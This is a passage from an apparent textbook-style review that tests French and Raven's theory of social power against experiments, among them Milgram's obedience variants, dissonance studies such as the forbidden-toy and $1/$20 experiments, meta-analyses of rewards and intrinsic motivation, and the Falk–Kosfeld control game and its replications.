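Kelman's comparison of speakers did not include legitimate power. The best-known evidence on it comes from the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher," to give increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, to a "learner" played by an actor.

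Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked Milgram's results against his handwritten data sheets in *Meta-Milgram*. In the baseline version, with the learner crying out from the next room and the experimenter present, 25 of 40 participants (62.5%) went to 450 volts. The familiar figure of 65% is 26 of 40, the result in several variants, including one in which the learner mentioned heart trouble.

If the participants obeyed because they thought the experimenter had a right to give them orders, French and Raven's theory predicts that they should have carried on after he left. Milgram tried several versions in which he did leave, and another in which he stayed but gave no orders about the level of shock:

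| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter stays and gives orders (baseline) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves, telling the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves another "teacher" in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Experimenter leaves, and another "teacher" suggests shock levels without authority | 4 of 20 (20%) |
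| Participant chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In the version that people usually describe as giving orders by telephone, the experimenter said he had to go, told the participant to continue, and left a phone number where he could be reached. Obedience fell by 40 percentage points. It fell by 25 points when he also left recorded instructions.

These groups are small, so some variation is expected. In two versions that differed only in which actors played the experimenter and the learner, 26 of 40 participants obeyed with one pair and 20 of 40 with the other, a difference of 15 percentage points. The drop after the experimenter left is too large for that kind of variation to explain, at least in the version without recorded instructions. Across all the versions they analyzed, Haslam and colleagues found that the odds of full obedience were about a third as high when the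 experimenter was out of the room, after adjusting for other differences (p = .003).

Much of the obedience therefore depended on the experimenter's presence. It is less clear whether it depended on surveillance, because an experimenter who leaves also stops talking. In the baseline version he could urge a hesitant participant to go on, and tape recordings show that he often went well beyond the four prompts in the official script. French and Raven would describe his absence as a loss of influence as well as surveillance. He may have had as much power as before but used less of it.

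The version with recorded instructions kept some of the orders but removed the observer. Obedience was lower than in the baseline but higher than when the participant continued alone, as one would expect if both orders and surveillance mattered. But the difference between the two versions without an experimenter in the room is six people out of 40, which could easily be chance. In a better test, the experimenter would stay in the room and keep giving orders but be unable to see which switch the participant pressed.

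Counting only the participants who went all the way to 450 volts can also exaggerate how much power the experimenter lost when he left. Participants were under pressure from the experimenter to continue and from the learner's distress to stop, and a modest shift in either could change what many of them did. Full obedience fell to 16 of 40 when the learner sat in the same room and to 12 of 40 when the participant had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate, although the experimenter was still present and his authority had not changed.

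The version in which participants chose the shock level themselves better shows what they wanted. Only one in 40 went to the maximum, so the people who gave 450-volt shocks in the baseline evidently didn't do so because they had come to favor it. They may still have accepted that a scientist was entitled to decide, which legitimate power would require, or trusted his judgment that the procedure was safe, which would be expert power. Both should persist after he leaves, so the fall in obedience when he left suggests that neither was the whole explanation. Some participants may have found it hard to refuse a man standing next to them.

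Reicher, Haslam and Smith, whose work *Meta-Milgram* cites, proposed that Milgram's participants obeyed when they identified with the experimenter more than with the learner. In French and Raven's terms, this would make the experimenter's influence closer to referent power.

### Did the experimenter's legitimacy matter?

Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, of whom 323 (43.6%) obeyed fully. They left out two versions because going to 450 volts in those meant disobeying the experimenter. (In one of them the learner asked to continue and the experimenter said to stop. All 20 participants stopped.)

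"Meta-Milgram" lists legitimacy among eight factors that influenced obedience, but the effect was the opposite of what French and Raven would predict. In the statistical model, participants were more likely to obey an illegitimate authority, meaning another supposed participant, than the experimenter (p = .004). The simple comparison showed no reliable difference, with 38% obeying the illegitimate authority and 44% the experimenter (p = .42).

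Haslam and colleagues warn that the effect in the model may be unreliable, and the design of the experiments makes this plausible. Only two versions, with 40 participants between them, had an illegitimate authority. In both, the experimenter had also left, and in one, nobody gave firm orders. This leaves very few cases for separating these influences. The model's estimate of the effect of the experimenter's absence comes largely from the versions in which the participant was alone, and its results then show more obedience when another "teacher" was in charge. That may have happened only because somebody was still in the room giving orders.

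French and Raven would also probably not call the other "teacher" illegitimate. Before leaving, the experimenter gave him the authority to choose the shock levels, and French and Raven count delegation by an accepted authority as a source of legitimate power. By their definition, the 55% who obeyed in this version were obeying a legitimate authority. When the other "teacher" had no such authority, only 20% obeyed. This difference does not clearly support the theory, because he was now making suggestions instead of deciding, and participants in the other versions without firm orders also rarely went to 450 volts.

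The setting seems to have mattered little. Milgram repeated the experiment in a shabby office in Bridgeport, an industrial city, where 19 of 40 participants (47.5%) obeyed. He used the version in which the learner mentions heart trouble. At Yale, that version had produced 65% obedience with one pair of actors and 50% with another, and the lower figure is one person more than in Bridgeport. Textbooks often conclude that Yale's prestige made a difference, but they compare Bridgeport with the 62.5% from a different Yale version.

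These findings do not show that legitimacy was unimportant. In French and Raven's theory, legitimacy is a belief held by the target, but the analysis classified the experimenter's status without measuring what participants thought of him. Participants may have thought a man in a Bridgeport office was as entitled to run a study as a man at Yale. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that they could not take account of how participants understood the situation, and Milgram's notes suggest that some versions of the experiment were hard to take seriously. A participant who suspected that the shocks were fake could go to 450 volts without feeling obliged to obey.

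### What a single session can show about lasting change

Most people in these experiments met the influencer only once. One meeting is enough to show whether they behave differently when the influencer is absent, but many of French and Raven's predictions concern longer relationships. They expected people who repeatedly receive rewards to grow fond of the person giving them, and people who obey out of duty to make the behavior part of their own values, but a child promised a film pass in a single meeting has no time for either change.

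Kelman recognized the problem. He designed his model around a single message from one speaker to an audience because he planned to run that kind of experiment, but from the start he wanted to apply the model to longer relationships. He later studied psychotherapy, particularly group therapy, where people influence one another over a longer period. He also ran or supervised several more experiments on the model, but never completed the systematic series he had planned or published the book meant to report it.

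Unpublished work was not unusual in this area. In 1980, Kelman wrote that most of the experiments he and his colleagues had run in the 1960s on a related subject, how acting against one's attitudes changes them, were still unpublished. If experiments with clear results were more likely to be published, the published record makes the theory look better supported than it is.

The comic-book study's second questionnaire shows that some change lasted five or six days, in a setting where nobody was asking the children to change. This is better evidence of private acceptance than an answer given minutes after a talk, but it can't show whether the children still liked jungle comics at the end of the year. By then, the difference between the groups might have grown as the assured-reward children forgot what they had written for a prize, or shrunk as they forgot how much they had resented the speaker.

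Measuring opinions more than once would help to tell these apart. Hovland and Weiss (1951) had already designed such an experiment, in which they presented identical messages from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources and examined both how people first responded and how much they retained. Only repeated measurements can show whether the effects of two sources move closer together or further apart, as in the sleeper effect, where opinion drifts toward a distrusted speaker's position after a delay.

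Even a long delay would not be enough to test some of the predictions. Two of the employees in French and Raven's factory example behave differently from each other only the second time their supervisor leaves, so an experiment that removed him once would put both men in the same category.

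## Experiments on mild and severe pressure

In Kelman's comic-book experiment, more children wrote what the speaker wanted when the reward was assured than when it was uncertain, but their ratings changed less. A few years later, the American psychologist Leon Festinger published a theory that predicts this pattern for both rewards and threats.

The theory concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict. Someone who finds a task dull but has just told a stranger it was fun has two such thoughts. She can't take back what she said, but she can decide that the task wasn't so bad. Whether she does depends partly on what other reasons she had for saying it. If somebody paid her well or threatened her, she knows why she said it. She is more likely to change her opinion if the pressure was too slight to explain much. Psychologists call this insufficient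 justification.

Festinger and Carlsmith, in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), expressed the idea as a ratio:

*dissonance depends on D ÷ (D + C)*

D is the sum of everything that conflicts with what the person did, and C is the sum of everything that fits with it, including any rewards and threats. Neither has a unit, but invented numbers show how the ratio behaves. Suppose the tuberculosis patient's tablets make her sick, which counts for 6 against taking them. Her doctor's warning that he will be disappointed if she stops might count for 2, giving a ratio of 0.75. A threat to drop her as a patient might count for 18, giving a ratio of 0.25. After the milder threat, she has a greater need for another reason to take the tablets, so she may decide that they aren't so unpleasant.

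But if the threat is too weak to make her take the tablets, she has nothing to justify. Festinger and Carlsmith predicted the most change when the pressure is just enough to produce compliance, and less with every increase beyond that. A doctor would have trouble finding that level, since it depends on how much the patient dislikes the tablets.

French and Raven's theory doesn't predict these results. It implies that a patient who takes her tablets under a mild threat will stop when the doctor stops counting them, just like a patient under a severe threat. Festinger's theory predicts that the patient under the mild threat is more likely to continue.

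### The forbidden toy

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) studied 22 children at the Harvard Preschool to test the prediction for threats. The 11 girls and 11 boys were all about four years old, and they knew the experimenter well because he had spent several weeks playing with them.

The experimenter showed each child five toys, among them a battery-powered tank, a steam shovel and a set of dishes and pans. He then held up two toys at a time and asked which one the child would rather play with. He did this for all ten pairs and ranked the toys from first to fifth. He put the second-ranked toy on a table and the others on the floor. He said he had to go out for a few minutes, and the child could play with any toy except the one on the table.

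In the mild version, he added he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was "just a baby."

The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes. One or two children touched the forbidden toy, but none played with it. He then came back, let the child play with all five toys, including the forbidden one, and repeated the ranking. Each child went through the procedure once with each threat, about 45 days apart, and half heard the mild threat first.

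| Threat | Toy rose in the ranking | Stayed second | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Severe | 14 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| None (experimenter took the toy away) | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The difference between the two threats was significant (p < .003), but most of it comes from children who liked the toy more after the severe threat. Aronson and Carlsmith added the condition in the last row to find out why. Several weeks after the main experiment, they brought back half the children, and the experimenter took the second-ranked toy with him when he left. The toy rose in the rankings of 64% of these children, the same share as after the severe threat. The severe threat therefore probably did not affect the toy's appeal. The children may have grown bored with the other four toys, or noticed this one because an adult had singled it out. The mild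 threat counteracted this general rise.

The extra condition also helps to rule out a statistical explanation. A toy in second place can rise only one place but fall three. If children were answering partly at random, it would therefore tend to fall, but it never fell when there was no threat.

Unlike in Kelman's experiment, the same proportion of children complied under each kind of pressure, because both threats stopped every child.

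The experiment has other weaknesses. The man who made the threats also asked the questions, so he knew which threat each child had heard and could have influenced the answers without meaning to. Some children may also have tried to please him by telling him they didn't want the toy, which would be public compliance. But he had already let them play with it by then, and a wish to please him should have been at least as strong after the severe threat. Although the mild threat changed the overall pattern, only 8 of the 22 children ranked the toy lower than before.

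Both threats were forms of coercion. The mild threat, annoyance, was the personal kind that Raven later distinguished, and the severe threat added a material loss and an insult. The amount of pressure therefore mattered within a single base, so it would be too simple to say that coercion produces only surface compliance, even if that is true of severe threats.

French and Raven could reply that the children obeyed for reasons other than the mild threat. A four-year-old may think that a grown-up has a right to forbid things, which is legitimate power, or may want to stay friends with a man who has been playing with her for weeks. Either motive would help explain why the children obeyed after he had left the room, when coercive power should have weakened, although they may also have assumed that he would find out. Neither motive explains why some of them came to like the toy less, because someone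 who obeys out of duty or friendship can still want what she has given up.

### Weeks later, without the threat

Aronson and Carlsmith thought it ambitious to expect one mild threat to put a child off a toy for good. Each child came back after about 45 days, though, so they could check how the child ranked the toy from the first session before the second one began. Of the 11 children who first heard the mild threat, 5 ranked the toy lower than they originally had and 1 ranked it higher. Of the 11 who first heard the severe threat, 2 ranked it lower and 3 higher. The difference was in the predicted direction but too small to be significant. They also had no comparison group of children who heard no threat, so some of the five who ranked the toy lower after the mild threat might have lost interest in it anyway.

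Freedman, in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), measured children's behavior rather than their rankings of the toys. He told them not to play with a very desirable toy, using either a high or a low threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, the children who had resisted got another chance to play with it, this time without the threat. French and Raven's theory calls for this kind of test. If only the threat had kept the children away, they should have played with the toy once the threat was removed.

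According to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, the effect of the mild threat persisted several weeks later. The chapter gives no figures, and a small difference would support the theory much less than a large one. The design also allows for a simpler explanation, because Freedman gave a second chance only to children who had resisted the first time. If the severe threat stopped more children at first, the children who came back in that group would have included more who badly wanted the toy. They would have been more likely to play with it whether or not any children had changed their minds about it.

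The same chapter explains the toy experiments without assuming that the child feels discomfort. A child who isn't sure how much she likes a toy may infer that she didn't want it very badly, because she left it alone when little was stopping her. After a severe threat, she can't infer what she likes from her behavior. This self-perception account applies best to people whose preferences are vague, which suggests that mild threats would do less to change the attitude of someone with a clear preference, such as a patient who vomits after every tablet.

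### When a ban makes the toy more attractive

The preschoolers' reaction may also depend on their age. Psych Web's *Psychological Reactance* describes an experiment that Allen and Allen published in 1974 with preschoolers and fourth graders. Each child ranked five toys, and an experimenter then said, without giving a reason, that the child could play with any of them except the third-ranked one. After about three minutes of questions on topics such as siblings, the child ranked the toys again. The preschoolers ranked the forbidden toy lower than before, and the fourth graders ranked it higher.

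The psychologist Jack Brehm called the older children's response reactance, the urge to resist when somebody restricts what one may do or think. Reactance can make a forbidden thing more desirable, and it can also reduce compliance. In a cooperative game that Brehm ran with Sensenig, nearly 70% of participants went along with a partner whose note stated a preference, but fewer than 40% did when the note told them what they "should" do.

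Allen and Allen's experiment doesn't refute insufficient justification. The experimenter kept the children busy instead of leaving them alone with the toy, so they didn't have to resist temptation and had no self-restraint to explain. But the ban came with no reason and no threat, which is about as mild as a ban can be, and it made the toy more attractive to fourth graders, who were only a few years older than the preschoolers in the forbidden-toy experiment. Adult patients and employees are probably more like the fourth graders, so the forbidden-toy result is a weak basis for advice about managing them.

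### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith had already tested the theory on adults, with rewards. Male students at Stanford University each spent half an hour filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then claimed that his assistant couldn't come in, and offered the student either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group did only the tasks.

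Afterwards, an interviewer asked each student how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. This was a reasonable test of private opinion, because students believed the interview was part of a separate project to improve the department's experiments, and their instructor had urged them to be frank. The interviewer didn't know how much each student had received.

The control group gave the tasks an average rating of −0.45. Students who had received $20 rated them at −0.05, which was not significantly different, while those who had received $1 rated them at +1.35. The $1 group differed significantly from both the control group (p = .02) and the $20 group (p = .03). Money had bought the same statement from both paid groups, but only the smaller sum was followed by a clear change of opinion. (This is a different matter from whether rewards spoil people's interest in tasks they already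 enjoy, since these tasks were dull to begin with.)

Kelman had suggested that people persuade themselves by thinking up arguments, so the students who received $1 might have persuaded themselves more by trying harder to be convincing. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who didn't know how much each student was paid scored them. The $20 students scored slightly higher for persuasiveness and on every other measure, so greater effort by the $1 students can't explain the result.

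The exclusions are more of a problem. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 7 of the 27 students in the $1 group and 4 of the 24 in the $20 group, leaving 20 in each. Most of those discarded had become suspicious or refused the job. Two in the $1 group told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they were supposed to say it was fun, and a third asked for her phone number so that he could explain later. These three would probably have rated the tasks as dull, so leaving them out may have raised the $1 average. Kelman's study has the same fault in a more serious form, and Festinger and Carlsmith had criticized it for that.

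### Replacing payment with choice

Later researchers mostly stopped varying the payment. They had people write an essay against their own views, telling some that they were free to refuse and instructing the others to write it. The instruction, like the $20, was meant to give people an outside reason for what they had done. Those who felt free to refuse would lack that reason, so they were expected to change their attitudes more.

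Many of these experiments were small. Croyle and Cooper (1983) had ten students in each group and found a very large effect (d = 2.40, meaning the group averages were 2.4 standard deviations apart). In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version of this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and published their analysis plan in advance.

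In nearly every laboratory, the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. Two groups wrote arguments in favor of a rise. The experimenter reminded one group that the task was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. The experimenter told the other group to begin. A third group was free to refuse but wrote about other policies the university should look into. Most students had rated their opinion on fees at least a week earlier, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree with a rise) to 9 (strongly agree). Everyone rated it right after writing.

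| Group | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Opinion of a fee rise beforehand | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for higher fees, instructed | 4.44 | 1.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 1.62 | +0.47 |

Students who could refuse felt freer, but they changed their opinions no more than those who had only followed instructions. The difference in change was 0.03 of a point (d = 0.02), and no other analysis produced a difference as large as d = 0.05. In their main analysis, Vaidis and colleagues included students who had refused or written the wrong kind of essay, which avoids the problem with the $1 study. Leaving these students out barely changed the result.

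Students who argued for higher fees did move about half a point further toward supporting them than those who wrote about other policies, though they remained firmly opposed, at about 2.6 out of 9. They also reported feeling more uncomfortable and more conflicted while writing, as Festinger's theory predicts. But among the students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up less favorable to a fee rise, which fits poorly with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. The students may have convinced themselves with their own arguments, as Kelman had suggested. That would be closer to informational power than to insufficient justification, except that the students supplied the reasons themselves.

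Critics replied that the experimenter's words matter less than how free a person feels. Pauer, Linne and Erb, in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), reanalyzed the data and found that students who had argued for the unpopular policy brought their attitudes into line with their essays only if they reported high freedom of choice. But the students had not been randomly assigned to feel free, and they answered the question about freedom after giving their opinion on fees, so the influence could have run the other way. Students who still hated the idea of higher fees might have been more likely to remember being made to write the essay than students who had warmed to it.

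Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues report in *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter, that some critics also suggested an experimenter's reminder that people are free to refuse may mean less now than it did in 1983. These critics pointed out that people now routinely "choose" to accept cookies on websites just to save effort. This is possible, but the students who heard the reminder did report feeling a good deal freer.

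In their reply, *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers and colleagues maintained that the results raise substantial concerns about the method's reliability. Buttlar and colleagues, who include one of the replication's two lead authors, summarize the reply's main argument: the critics' explanations came after the results and were not predictions of the theory. This seems right, although the explanations could still be true. An experiment could test them by using a stronger method to change how free people felt and measuring their attitudes later.

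The replication tested the effect of choice, with no threats and no difference in payment. In French and Raven's terms, an experimenter who tells students to begin writing is using legitimate power, but students who heard the instruction still rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale. They had a slightly better excuse for complying than the other students, but a much weaker one than a child who expects to lose a friend and all his toys. The result therefore can't show that severe and mild threats have the same effect on what people think.

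It does weaken the case for insufficient justification as a general explanation, because researchers had treated choice as another way of varying justification. It is also a reason for caution about the older, smaller experiments. The forbidden-toy experiment had 22 children and the payment experiment had 20 students in each group, and an effect that had looked very large with ten students in each group nearly disappeared when thousands took part. A comparably large experiment on threats would need mild and severe threats that both secured nearly complete obedience, and would have to measure what people did weeks after the threat had gone.

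## Experiments on rewards, monitoring and control

Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to praise a dull task. In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci studied what happens when people receive a reward for something they already enjoy. French and Raven's theory suggests that people may do more of the activity while the reward lasts, but should then go back to doing as much as they would have done without it. Deci suspected that they would do less once the reward stopped.

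### The free-choice measure

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, explain how psychologists usually measure it. One group does a task for a reward, and a control group does the same task for nothing. The experimenter then withdraws the reward, gives everyone some free time to carry on with the task or do something else, and measures how long they carry on.

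Suppose the children in a control group spend 8 minutes of their free time drawing. If children who earlier earned a prize for drawing also spend 8 minutes, the prize had no lasting effect, as French and Raven would expect. If they spend 6 minutes, the prize undermined their interest, and if they spend 10, it increased it.

Deci had people solve puzzles or write headlines for a student newspaper, and those who had received a reward did less of the task once the reward stopped. Another early experiment had the same result with nursery-school children, using only the roughly half who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity.

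The free-choice measure doesn't require people to describe their own motives, which they may not know. But a child who drew busily to earn a prize may draw less afterward because they have had enough of drawing for one day, rather than because they have lost interest in it.

### Which rewards reduced interest

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) combined 142 randomized laboratory experiments, presumably including many of the same ones. The table gives the effects on free-choice behavior in standard deviations. A negative number means people who had received the reward spent less time on the task than the control group.

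| Type of reward | 1999 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible, such as money or prizes | lower | −0.39 |
| Expected | lower | −0.41 |
| For doing the task at all | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Unexpected | no reduction | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Positive feedback | higher | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.40 is moderate. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the rewarded group would spend less time on the task than a randomly chosen person from the control group in about 61% of pairings, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

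Unexpected rewards did no detectable harm. They can't have been anyone's reason for doing the task, so the harm seems to come from working for a reward rather than from receiving one.

Positive feedback is harder to fit into the typology. Raven counted approval as a personal reward, which should stop working when nobody is there to give it. But feedback can also be informative. A student who hears that she solved a puzzle faster than most people learns something about herself that she can still believe after the experimenter leaves. In French and Raven's terms, that influence would be expert or informational power.

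Deci and Ryan's explanation, cognitive evaluation theory, makes a similar distinction. It predicts that a reward will reduce interest if people feel it is controlling them, and may increase interest if it makes them feel competent. A prize for doing well could have both effects, which may be why it reduced free-choice behavior less than a prize for taking part.

### What people said about their interest

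The effects were weaker when researchers asked people how interesting they had found the task. In the 1999 analysis, rewards for doing the task at all lowered reported interest by 0.15 standard deviations, and rewards for finishing it lowered it by 0.17. Lehtivuori found a similar drop from rewards for doing the task (0.16), but rewards for doing it well slightly raised reported interest (0.11).

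People's behavior may have changed more than their opinion of the task because they had become tired of it, or because they had lost interest without noticing. The two measures would be easier to reconcile if the free-choice period came some days after the reward, when any tiredness had worn off.

In a few small experiments, the timing of a reward affected reported interest. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, paid 87 Chinese students a basic fee to read extracts from the *Meditations*. They promised some students an extra 5 yuan, to be paid right after the session, promised others the same sum three days later, and offered the rest nothing extra. Average interest was 5.15 out of 7 with the immediate bonus, 4.41 with the delayed bonus and 3.77 with no bonus. The bonus was therefore associated with higher interest, at least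 when it was paid promptly.

In a second experiment, with 58 students, those who had received the prompt bonus were still more interested in a similar text three days later than those who had received the delayed one, although no further payment was due. But the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so the result can't show whether the prompt payment raised interest or the delayed one lowered it.

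### Rewards for things people don't enjoy

Nearly all the experiments on free-choice behavior used simple tasks, such as puzzles or drawing, and Promberger and Marteau point out that about half of them studied children. Participants generally already liked the tasks. When a task was boring, rewards did no harm and sometimes had a small benefit.

Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from this difference between interesting and boring tasks. Other meta-analyses found that rewards do only limited harm, partly because they included boring tasks. Deci and his colleagues replied that the question had always been about interesting ones. Both sides could be right, since they were averaging over different activities. Employers and doctors mostly offer rewards for things that people would not otherwise do enough of, so the results for boring tasks are usually more relevant to them.

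The tuberculosis patient probably has no love of tablets for a reward to spoil. In one trial that Promberger and Marteau describe, researchers paid patients for following their medical treatment, and four weeks after the payments stopped these patients did no worse than the control group. Other health programs had similar results:

- **Smoking:** Across 19 studies, people quit more often while they were receiving payments. Afterwards, the paid and unpaid groups did not differ overall, though in the largest study the paid group still had a higher quit rate at 15 months.
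- **Weight:** Nine trials found no difference between paid and unpaid groups once the payments had ended.
- **Exercise:** College students whom researchers had paid to go to the gym went more often than a control group after the payments stopped.
- **Vegetables:** Children who had earned stickers for eating a vegetable ate more of it than other children up to three months later.

The results for smoking and weight are close to what French and Raven predicted for reward. Deci's result, a drop below the control group's level, did not appear, though it may have been too small to detect in some of the trials.

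Some of the change in the gym and vegetable experiments lasted after the rewards ended, which went beyond what the theory predicted. French and Raven expected rewards to have lasting effects when people came to like whoever gave them. A simpler explanation is that the rewards got people to try something, and they then formed a habit or a taste for it. A doctor who pays a patient to exercise may therefore produce a lasting change even if the patient doesn't come to like the doctor more.

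Another of these trials compared a reward with something closer to referent power. African American veterans with diabetes received either payments for controlling their blood sugar or the help of a peer mentor. After six months, the payments had made no clear difference, while the veterans with mentors had done better than the control group. The mentors may also have passed on useful information, so it isn't clear which kind of power produced the improvement.

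### When money displaces an obligation

Economists study a related effect called motivation crowding out. They usually compare behavior while an incentive is in place, and they include penalties as well as rewards. Promberger and Marteau report that in one survey, support for a nearby nuclear waste repository fell from about 50% to about 25% when the question included an offer of compensation. In another study, volunteers who received a small payment worked fewer hours than those who received nothing.

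In a study of daycare centers, parents were late to collect their children more often after the centers introduced a fine for lateness. This continued after the centers dropped the fine.

French and Raven's formula for coercive power would predict at least a small improvement in punctuality, since the fine made lateness more expensive. One explanation for the lack of improvement is that parents had felt they owed it to the staff to arrive on time, and the fine turned that obligation into a charge they could choose to pay. If so, the centers replaced legitimate power with a weak form of coercive power, and removing the fine did not restore the legitimate power.

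These cases all involve a conflict of interest between people, which most health behaviors do not. The parents wanted more time and the staff wanted to go home. A doctor and a patient who both want the patient to recover have less reason to treat a payment as a bargain between opponents.

Lehtivuori also analyzed 42 samples of employees and found no overall relationship between rewards and intrinsic motivation. For performance-based pay, the average correlation was 0.05, which was not significant, and the results varied greatly between samples. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) where employees saw the pay as more controlling than informative. Base salary and positive feedback each had a correlation of 0.19 with motivation, so each accounts for about 4% of the differences in motivation between employees.

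These studies don't test what happens when a reward stops, because the employees were still receiving their pay. The correlations also can't show whether higher pay makes people enjoy their work or people who enjoy their work earn more.

### A game about control

Employers can also limit what employees are free to do. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, the economists Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested how people react to such limits in a two-player game. The agent, who stands for an employee, starts with 120 units of money and decides how many to give to the principal, who stands for the employer. The principal receives two units for each unit the agent gives up.

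If the agent gives nothing, she keeps 120 units and the principal gets none. If she gives 40, each of them ends up with 80. Before she decides, the principal can leave her free to give any amount or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version. Each agent stated in advance what she would give in either case.

If agents cared only about money, they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when the principal imposed one, so imposing it would always pay. A fair-minded agent who planned to give 30 units would have no obvious reason to change her mind because of a minimum of 10. But she might take offense. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, separate the two effects with a formula, which in units given comes to:

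*effect of control = forced increase + reaction*

*forced increase = max(minimum − free amount, 0)*

*reaction = amount under the minimum − max(minimum, free amount)*

The free amount is what the agent would give if the principal left her alone. Suppose the minimum is 10. A selfish agent whose free amount is 0 now gives 10, so the forced increase is 10 and there is no reaction. A generous agent whose free amount is 30 takes offense and gives 12, so the forced increase is 0 and the reaction is −18. A principal facing one of each gains 10 units from the first and loses 18 from the second, and each unit is worth double to him. French and Raven similarly define influence as a push minus the resistance that the same act provokes.

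In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, agents' resistance to a minimum gift of 5 units lowered gifts by more than the minimum raised them. When the principal imposed it, 64% of agents gave less, and the average gift fell from 25.1 units to 12.2. The agents who gave less had been generous, and cut their average gift from about 32 units to 10. With a minimum of 10, 57% gave less. With a minimum of 20, about as many agents gave more as gave less, because the higher minimum forced selfish agents to give more.

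Most principals seem to have expected this. Only 26% imposed the minimum of 5, and only 29% imposed the minimum of 10. When asked, most agents who had reacted badly described the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

A further version supports the first part of that explanation. When the experimenters, rather than the principal, set a minimum of 10, the negative reaction disappeared. The agents had just as little freedom as before, but no reason to think that the principal distrusted them. This also fits *Watching over your own*, in which people thought less of a leader from their own group who watched them closely.

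The game tests French and Raven's assumption that an act of control can provoke enough resistance to cancel its own effect. It does not directly test coercive power. An agent cannot disobey the minimum, so she has no punishment to fear, and the principal can tell what she gave him whether or not he imposed the minimum.

### The game in Jena and Trento

Ploner and colleagues repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 units in three experiments with a total of 364 students. They ran two of the experiments at the University of Jena in Germany and one at the University of Trento in Italy. The original participants were students in Zurich.

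| Sample | Minimum | Average gift when free | Average gift under the minimum | Agents who gave less under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich (original) | 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 64% |
| | 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 57% |
| Jena, first sample | 5 | 16.7 | 13.8 | 40% |
| | 10 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 28% |
| Trento | 5 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 29% |
| | 10 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 23% |
| Jena, second sample | 5 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 41% |
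| | 10 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 45% |

Some agents did react badly to control, but they were no longer the majority. In the first Jena sample with a minimum of 10, 28% of agents gave less when controlled, by an average of 16.5 units, while 59% gave more, by an average of about 9. Per 100 agents, the losses total about 455 units and the gains about 540, so the two effects nearly cancel. Principals in that sample were right to be less trusting than principals in Zurich, and 83% of them imposed the minimum.

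Each row for Jena and Trento covers only about 30 agents, so any one of these figures could be quite inaccurate. But the share who gave less was below the original figure in all six comparisons.

The students in Zurich differed mainly in giving more when no minimum was imposed. When one was imposed, gifts were similar everywhere, between about 12 and 18 units. Students in Zurich could therefore reduce their gifts by more in response to control, while a student in Trento who already gave nothing could not express her annoyance by giving less.

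It isn't clear why the students in Zurich were more generous. Reviewers of the Jena experiment suggested that people from the former East Germany might mind authority less. The Trento experiment counts against this. Italians score more than twice as high as East Germans on a survey measure of self-expression, yet fewer of the students in Trento reacted badly. The fixed fee may also have mattered. Participants in the original experiment received the equivalent of 6.50 euros for turning up, but those in the first Jena sample received 2.50, so they depended more on what they earned in the game.

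Ploner and colleagues wrote that their results "largely conflict" with the original. Two years later, after a fourth repetition had brought the total to 476 participants, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) reached a milder conclusion in the published version of *Hidden costs of control*. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that these are usually too small to make it a significantly worse choice. That is probably the fairest reading of the game as a whole. Control makes some people less cooperative, and whether it benefits the person imposing it depends on how many people would have cooperated freely.

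### Less monitoring at work

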